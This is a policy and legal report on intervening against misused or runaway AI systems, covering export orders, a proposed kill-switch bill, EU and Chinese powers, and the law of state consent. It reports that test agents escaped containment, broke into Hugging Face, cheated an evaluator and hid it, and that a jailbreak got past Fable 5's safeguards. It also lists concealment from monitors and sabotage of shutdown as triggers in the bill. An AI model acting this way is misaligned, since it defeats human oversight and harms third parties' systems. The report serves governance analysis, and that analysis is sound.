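# Who may authorise, fund and direct joint action against a misused or runaway AI system

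## The targets, the measures and the states involved

An intervention against an AI system is action by outsiders to limit, disable or stop it, usually because it is causing serious harm and the people who run it cannot or will not stop it. The outsiders may be governments, other companies or an international organisation, and their actions range from closing a customer's account to bombing a data centre. Inside one country, police, courts and regulators have powers for much of this. Across borders, no standing international body has the task, and the nearest thing so far is a proposal. On 21 September 2026, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries declared at the United Nations that AI must remain under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification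 and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. These functions do not include switching off a dangerous system.

Two kinds of problem could call for intervention. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm, as when a gang uses one to break into banks. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. This second definition follows *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Misuse involves people who can be arrested, deterred or bargained with, whereas after a loss of control there may be only a company that wants the system stopped as much as anyone does. The House of Lords Library noted that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively evade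 control will become a significant risk. A victim may also be unable to tell misuse from loss of control in the first days, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, and had relaxed their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they exploited flaws in its research network, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

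The UN panel wrote in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps. The panel traced the behaviour back to May. Agents had been getting round network restrictions, passing messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it. Around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, dpa-AFX reported. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that during those days the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing workers, took full administrator control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

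Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the break-in. The company then closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. It named two possibilities, both of which pointed to misuse and turned out to be wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

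According to Avcioglu, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and published its admission on 21 July. The company stressed that its own security team had made the discovery. But Reuters, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a technical report OpenAI released on 26 August showed the company had also missed several earlier warning signs. For about a week, then, OpenAI did not know that it needed to switch the agents off, and Hugging Face did not know which company to ask. A government that wanted to order a shutdown on 16 July would not have known where to send the order.

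Hugging Face's defence depended on a Chinese model. The company needed an AI system to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Fortune (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack as well, but Hugging Face's own account mentions it only in the later analysis. Hugging Face did not need Z.ai's permission to run the model, which was a great help when time was short. Because no permission is needed, an open-weight model is also very hard to stop when someone misuses it. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models.

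The UN panel published its assessment on 21 September, two days before the Security Council heard from the heads of AI companies on the same risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, but it observed that such failures can cross national borders. It suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a question of how companies are run, and that states may have to treat it as part of their shared security.

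Critics think this lets the company off. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel turned corporate misconduct into a technical puzzle and pushed ordinary liability aside. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that talk of rogue agents will hamper the inquiries that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened. (Members of Congress, for their part, cited the breach when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.)

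This dispute affects who should act. The law of the company's own country may be enough if the problem is company conduct, but other states have a better claim to a say if agents can escape any company's control. The facts of July partly support both sides. OpenAI was able to deactivate the research model behind most of the activity once it looked, so the failures were in containment and attention, which are a company's job. But agents that no person was steering did damage in someone else's systems. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the incident was hardly a test of what happens when the developer and the victim are in different countries.

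### Four kinds of target

Outsiders' options depend first on who runs the system. When a company hosts a model, it keeps the model on computers it controls, and customers use it over the internet. The company can close one account or withdraw the whole model. The difficulty is getting the company to notice a problem and act.

A system run by a state is a much harder target. Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI agents to attack a neighbouring country's power grid. The government that could order the agency to stop is itself responsible for the attack, and any outside attempt to disable the system is an act against a state, which risks retaliation.

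A criminal group running an open-weight model has the parameters on its own machines, so the developer cannot recall them. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that users can sometimes remove such a model's guardrails, and that observers estimate open models are only three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the July attack. The state where the group's members and machines are located can still reach them if it is willing and competent.

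Joint action might also target agents that spread with no operator in charge, copying themselves onto computers without their owners' knowledge. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. If this happened, there would be nobody to ask, arrest or sanction, and the hijacked computers might be in dozens of countries.

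These targets can overlap. A criminal can be a customer of a hosted service, and for several days in July the agents from a company's internal test were, in practice, agents without an operator.

### The ladder of measures

The available measures form a rough ladder, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Measure | What happens | Who can normally take it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Outsiders ask a company, a server owner or a government to stop the system | Anyone |
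| Suspended access | The provider closes accounts or switches the model off | The provider, by choice or on its government's order |
| Seized servers | Police take or disconnect the machines | The state where the machines stand |
| Cyber operation | Specialists enter or disrupt the machines remotely, without the owner's agreement | A state at home, under its own law; abroad, it needs consent or another legal basis |
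| Sanctions | States freeze assets or restrict trade, for instance in computer chips | Each state within its own jurisdiction; the UN Security Council for all members |
| Force | Soldiers raid a data centre, or aircraft destroy it | The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation; a state may also consent to it on its own soil |

The measures are ordered by political gravity, which is a poor guide to how fast they work. Sanctions are near the top, but they do not stop any computers. They pressure a person, a company or a government to change course, which may take months, while the intrusion into Hugging Face took three days. A cyber operation can work in minutes but may disable uninvolved systems that share the same machines.

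The useful measures also depend on the target. Suspending access solves most problems on a hosted service but does nothing about a downloaded model. Sanctions make sense against a state, but not against a botnet without an owner. Seizing a server stops a gang that has only one, but has little effect on agents with copies elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already moving their control channels between public services.

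### One case, three states

An AI system's developer, servers and victims may all be in different states. In a hypothetical case, a company in state A builds AI agents, and copies of them run on rented servers in state B. The copies break into hospital networks in state C and disable them, so doctors lose patient records and surgeons cancel operations. At first, nobody knows whether a criminal gave the agents this task or they began it without being told to. Hospitals are plausible victims. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) lists them among the services that more capable AI systems could put at greater risk.

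State A is the home state, which has legal authority over the company that developed or operates the system. If its law allows, A can order the company to suspend the agents, hand over logs and lend its engineers. If the agents in B must contact a model on the company's own computers for every step, the company can end the attack within minutes by cutting them off. If the whole model is on the servers in B, the company cannot stop the agents, A's police cannot go into B to disconnect the servers, and A's order produces only information.

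The rented machines are under the authority of B, the host state. B can compel the hosting firm to disconnect them, seize them as evidence, and arrest whoever rented them if that person is in B. It may be slow to see a reason to act, because all it can see is a paying customer with a lot of network traffic. It may also have good reason to hesitate, such as when other customers, perhaps another hospital, are using the same machines. B cannot make the company in A explain how the agents behave, or reach copies that have moved to a fourth country.

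State C is the affected state, where the harm occurs. It has the most urgent interest and the least control over the source. At home it can take hospitals offline, block traffic, move patients and open a criminal investigation. It can also ask A and B for help. It cannot lawfully send police into B, and in many states' view, a remote operation against the servers there would violate B's sovereignty unless C had a legal ground for it. One possible ground is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act that a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law, to make that state comply. This requires a breach by B, and hosting the servers may not be one. It also requires attribution, which means establishing who or what is responsible for the attack, in fact and in law. States rehearse attribution in cyber exercises, but Hugging Face had not managed it when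 it publicly disclosed the attack, even with a full log.

Each state has part of what is needed. A has the company's knowledge and perhaps the ability to switch the system off, B has the machines, and C has the evidence of harm.

### Authorising, paying and directing

If the three agree to act together, they still have to decide who authorises the operation, who pays for it and who directs it, and these need not be the same party.

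Authorisation is a decision, by someone with the legal power to make it, that permits an otherwise forbidden act. B can authorise action against the servers on its territory by invitation, which is a state's valid consent to action by others on its territory or systems. B's consent does not oblige B to pay. The money might come from C, from the company in A, or from an international organisation whose members owe assessed contributions, which are payments set by a fixed scale rather than voluntary gifts. Separately, somebody must direct the action by deciding which machines to switch off first and when to halt, for example because a disconnected server is found to support an ambulance service. The company's engineers probably know most about that, but no government has an obvious reason to let them command its police.

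Whoever holds one of these powers will tend to seek the others. A state that pays for most of an operation will expect a say in the orders. A director under pressure may exceed the permission given, for example by disabling a whole data centre when B agreed only to the removal of one customer. An ad hoc coalition, a group of states formed for a single task without a standing organisation or a general mandate, faces the same difficulty because its members have to agree on all three powers from scratch while the harm continues. Hugging Face avoided these problems in July because it had authority over its own machines, paid for its own response and directed its own staff, which is a large part of why it could move so fast.

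A valid authorisation makes an act legal in the respect it covers. Legality is different from legitimacy, which is the right to decide and act that others have good reason to accept. State A might lawfully order its company to shut down the model worldwide at an hour's notice, without warning the clinics in other countries that depend on it. Those clinics would have good reason to object even though the order was lawful under A's law. If B had ignored C's calls for two days and patients had begun to die, C might enter the servers remotely, remove only the agents, and publish a full account the next morning. Many governments might accept that, including some whose lawyers would still call it a breach of B's sovereignty.

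## Orders from the developer's own government

A government can give orders to a company on its own soil without another state's permission, and it can enforce them through courts and fines. The company can usually carry them out remotely, so an order from the home state is the most direct way to shut down a hosted model. For example, in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every user in the world.

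### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

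The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, wrote that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly" (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both accounts may be true if Amazon's finding changed officials' minds.

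Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which export control law lets the Commerce Department use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. Normally the department has to publish a new restriction as a rule and invite comments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

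Lutnick warned that such services might use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick's order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the two models without a licence, wherever they were, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. It did not require a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic explained on 30 June that it cut off everybody because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order.

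The letter worked as an emergency stop only because Anthropic could not tell from its records which customers were foreigners. A company that checked passports at sign-up could have complied and kept serving Americans. Export law covers what reaches foreigners and gives the Commerce Department no obvious authority over a model that is doing damage inside the United States from its developer's own computers, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face a month later.

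Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) puts the outage at 18 days.

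In return for the release, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Meanwhile, without publishing an order, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

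Anthropic's later tests suggest that this bypass was minor. Several weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days of the order. Sacks described a much more serious problem, a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. Officials did have some reason to be nervous, because the public and restricted versions were the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards.

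### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The legal dispute is about what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face and considers three things that might count as the export.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary users. It would restrict the company's foreign researchers, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the problem. Some dangerous answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. That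 would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which the two sides disputed.

The government's position is weakest on access itself. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that legislators thought the government lacked this power.

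Export law treats some dealings inside the United States as exports, when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only answers, never the weights or the code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained about this practice, called distillation. The essay answers by analogy that the regulations exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It also notes that the regulation fits the order badly, because Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries to restrict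 all foreigners, including Canadians and Danes.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) criticises the letter's breadth, which it calls unprecedented, and its secrecy. It is less critical of the letter's form, since the department regularly sends similar ones to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so other companies could not tell whether they might be next or what they would have to fix. Some observers suspected a grudge, because Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist.

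No court settled any of this. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) records that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A customer, Legion LegalTech, an American firm with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to strike down the order, but it dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government got its shutdown, its new classifier and its promises on an untested legal theory. It can use the theory again, and the next company will face the same choice between a few weeks of negotiation and a lawsuit that may take longer than the shutdown. This helps anyone who needs a dangerous model switched off immediately, but allied governments and cyber defenders abroad lost a tool without warning and had no say in the decision.

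### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, concluded that the US government needed a power designed for the purpose. He wrote that the June order was a blunt trade instrument with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a short bill with a more graduated design, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

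The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. "Such technology" could mean the individual system or all the company's large systems together. On the first reading, a company's newest and most capable model would always fall outside the bill for its first months. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. On the second reading, the big developers are covered from the start, which is presumably the intention. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers is outside the bill on either reading. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise both definitions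 within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and could close some of these gaps.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. In writing these rules, the Secretary must consider graduated, milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

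The power to give emergency orders depends on that term. A covered incident is any of four things:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
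- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Of the listed triggers, only unintended conduct has to cause harm. An agent that changed its own safety settings without permission could trigger the power before it had hurt anyone. Misuse gets much less attention. When criminals turn a model against a bank, the model does what they intend but not what its developer intended, so the case seems to count only as unintended conduct, after ten deaths or $100 million in losses. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also presents the bill as an answer to the Fable and Mythos affair. It is hard to see how, because in June the government feared what a jailbroken model might do for foreign spies, and nothing on the list had happened yet.

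The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must find that a covered incident "has occurred" and may then order action proportionate to its nature and immediacy. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress.

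A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and the petition counts as refused if there is no reply. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is an improvement on June, when there was no petition and no agreed standard for a judge to apply. But a week offline may do most of the commercial damage before anyone outside the department reviews the case. The draft also sets no time limit on an order and does not require the Secretary to review it once the danger has passed.

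Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered systems, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times that income. It would be a much smaller burden for the largest developers. The Secretary also has to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the fine, so it would come late.

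#### The Hugging Face incident under the bill

The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack, but their bill may not cover it. The bill covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch and adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, whereas one of the models involved was unreleased.

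The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the episode was still "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. The timing suggests an oversight, because the draft has a print date of 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. Its drafters cannot have had the case in mind. They could fix the problem by adding a sentence saying that an activity no longer counts as testing once the system reaches somebody else's computers.

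Even with its flaws fixed, the bill would not have stopped this attack, because the Secretary would not have known which company to order. Once OpenAI had found the cause, it did not need an order. The bill does not require companies to detect when they need to use the off switch it mandates.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. The first objection is persuasive for attacks that last hours, but weaker for a model that goes on causing harm for weeks while its developer hesitates. The second is a plausible guess about how companies will behave.

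#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models mostly fall outside the bill. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for download but sells no hosted access to it is not a covered company. If a large American firm hosts the same model for paying customers, the Secretary may have authority over that firm's copy, but all other copies would keep running. The Secretary must consider how developers release their weights when revising the definitions, so a later rule could perhaps cover such developers, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Lieu seems to accept this limit. When he pressed for passage in August, he spoke of what "advanced closed-weight models" were already doing (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

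#### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, is not law, and on 26 November Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Its prospects would then be better in some respects, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the kill switch was one of several proposals and that there was no clear consensus on which would make it into legislation. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports, and its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,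 Frame and colleagues, 2026). The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. If another case like Fable 5 arose now, the Commerce Department would probably have to use the same kind of export letter again.

### Europe and China

The European Union has had a purpose-built power since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, through its AI Office, became able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). The duties themselves have applied since August 2025. Under Article 93 the Commission may require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company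 with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American bill's highest daily fine.

The procedure is designed to be careful. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a risk. The Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. None of these steps has a deadline measured in hours, and a company that wanted to delay could probably do so for months. However, the Commission can act before an incident occurs, so the European power is better suited than the American bill to a case like Fable 5, where officials fear what a model could do.

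Most leading models also come from developers based outside Europe. The Commission can bar an American company's model from the European market, but it cannot stop the same model from running for customers in Texas. Its position is close to the one Washington had with Anthropic only when the developer is European, like France's Mistral. The AI Act also has its own exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory, there would be an argument in Brussels much like the one over Lieu's draft.

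China relies on general emergency law, which it has extended to AI. A national emergency plan revised in early 2025 includes AI among the risks officials must prepare for. The more practical tools are in cybersecurity rules, which sort incidents into four grades of severity. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators within four hours, compared with 15 days under Lieu's bill. Separate rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to restrict or cut off users who break the law and to report them. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation, and can have foreign services blocked.

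These rules work quickly, but they are aimed more at unlawful content and network security than at an agent that ignores its operator. The 2023 measures do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so here too an internal test falls outside the AI rules, though an attack on somebody else's network would still come under cybersecurity law. Beijing's orders would also have limited effect on many of the leading Chinese models, because they are open-weight. If the government ordered Z.ai to take GLM-5.2 off the internet, the copy on Hugging Face would still work.

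### Many governments, one chatbot

Governments other than the home state's can still give orders within their own borders, and several did so in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within the week. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general sent a demand to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January.

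X made its first concession on 9 January, when it limited image generation through Grok on the network to paying subscribers. Several governments called this inadequate. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, with conditions.

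The pressure evidently had some effect, though nobody outside the company can say how much was due to the blocks and how much to the investigations, the bad press or the fear of losing business. It took about two weeks, during which users went on making the images. Anyone with a virtual private network, a common tool that makes a user appear to be in another country, could get round the blocks. The blocks also applied only to users inside the country that imposed them, so a man in Ohio could still use Grok to undress a photograph of a woman in Jakarta.

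X's own remedy partly followed the same borders, blocking some images only where the law forbade them. That may be tolerable for a product whose rules already differ by country. It would not work against agents attacking hospitals from rented servers abroad, because the hospitals' government could block the developer's website without affecting those servers.

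## Intervention at a state's invitation

A government that cannot reach a server abroad can ask the state where the server is located for permission to act there. With permission, an act that would otherwise breach sovereignty becomes ordinary cooperation. States give such permission every day, for instance when they let foreign aircraft cross their airspace. Consent is the least disputed ground for acting against an AI system in another country. It requires no vote at the United Nations and no proof that anybody broke the law, but the state must know it has a problem and want help.

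### What counts as consent

The basic rule is Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and although its articles are not a treaty, courts and governments rely heavily on them. Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to a particular act cannot later treat that act as a wrong against it, as long as the act stayed within the limits of the consent. Consent binds only the state that gave it, so if AI agents are running on machines in two countries, permission from one does not cover action in the other.

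Whoever consents must have the authority to do so for the state, and some acts require more authority than others. An official who can let foreign investigators inspect a log may have no power to admit foreign soldiers. A provincial governor may be unable to authorise an intervention that the national government could. A technician at a hosting firm who hands over a password can give at most the firm's permission, which does not amount to the state's consent.

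The state must also express its consent. An intervener cannot act on the assumption that the host would have agreed if it could have been reached. Later approval is a waiver, which ends the host's right to complain but is no help to a team that is still deciding whether it may go in.

Fraud, corruption, coercion and error can all make consent invalid, and error is a real danger in AI incidents. For example, a government might agree to a raid because investigators tell it that criminals are renting a set of servers. If the servers turn out to belong to its own research ministry, it could argue that it never agreed to what took place. Hugging Face's first public guesses about its attacker were wrong, so a careful request would set out what the requesting state does not know.

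It is harder to say how much pressure amounts to coercion. The nearest guide is the law of treaties, which voids a treaty that one state obtained by the threat or use of force. The states that negotiated that rule in 1969 condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but left it out of the rule. So if a chip-exporting country threatened to stop sales unless a host state let its specialists in, the host's consent would probably be legally valid, though other governments might reasonably doubt that it was freely given.

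#### Limits and withdrawal

The leading case on the limits of consent is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had let Ugandan troops into its eastern border area to deal with rebels. War broke out in August 1998, and Ugandan forces pushed far beyond that area. Uganda argued that its troops had Congolese consent until 11 September 1998, and that a ceasefire agreement signed at Lusaka in July 1999 renewed that consent.

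The judges rejected both claims. They held that a state can withdraw consent without any particular formality, and that the Congo had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest, when a regional summit at Victoria Falls closed. They found an earlier statement by President Kabila, published on 28 July, ambiguous. They also held that the consent covered only action against rebels near the border, so even if it had lasted longer, it could not have justified Uganda's campaign deep inside the country.

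A cyber team working on foreign servers would be in a similar position. If the host agreed that the team could isolate one customer's machines until Friday, copying every disk in the building or staying until Sunday would exceed that permission. Some breaches of the host's conditions, such as forgetting to send a daily report, would not make the team's presence unlawful. Kabila's statement shows why a team should stop and ask when a minister says something unclear about foreigners on the network. The team should also agree beforehand how to hand over a half-finished job, because partly removed agents may be harder to find than untouched ones.

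The rules are stricter for soldiers. The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011) is a non-binding resolution by a private association of international lawyers, but it is a careful statement of what many of them think the law is. It covers only the sending of armed forces in response to disorder below the level of civil war, including terrorism. The request must be valid and specific. Even if a treaty between the two states already provides for military help, the host must make a fresh request for each case, and it can withdraw its consent at any time, regardless of the treaty's terms. The helpers may not stay beyond the agreed period or use their presence to coerce the host. If help follows, the request must also go to the UN Secretary-General.

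States can consent to intervention before an emergency. Two governments could agree today that either may, after calling a named official, remotely disconnect a rented server used in an attack on a hospital. If the plan involved troops entering a data centre, then on the Institut's view the earlier agreement would settle only the terms, and a specific request would still be needed at the time.

### Whose consent the hospital case needs

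In the hospital case, the developer is in state A, the rented servers are in state B and the damage is in state C. C can invite anyone it likes onto its own networks. Specialists from an ally, or the company's engineers, could trace how the agents got in, remove them and help restore the patient records. International law requires only C's consent for this, though C's own law may also require the hospitals' permission.

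But the agents would still be running on servers in B, and could get into another hospital's systems by the evening. C's invitation does not cover those servers, however serious the harm to C. In practice C would probably ask B's police to disconnect the machines, which avoids most of the legal difficulty. B would need to invite foreign specialists only if its police lacked the skill, or if the agents might react to a clumsy disconnection by copying themselves elsewhere.

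If the agents depend on a model that the company hosts in A, C can ask the company or A's government to switch it off but cannot command either. If A refuses, C has no more right to break into the company's computers in A than into the rented servers in B. C may therefore need both B's consent to clear the servers and A's cooperation to stop the service.

#### When the host refuses or delays

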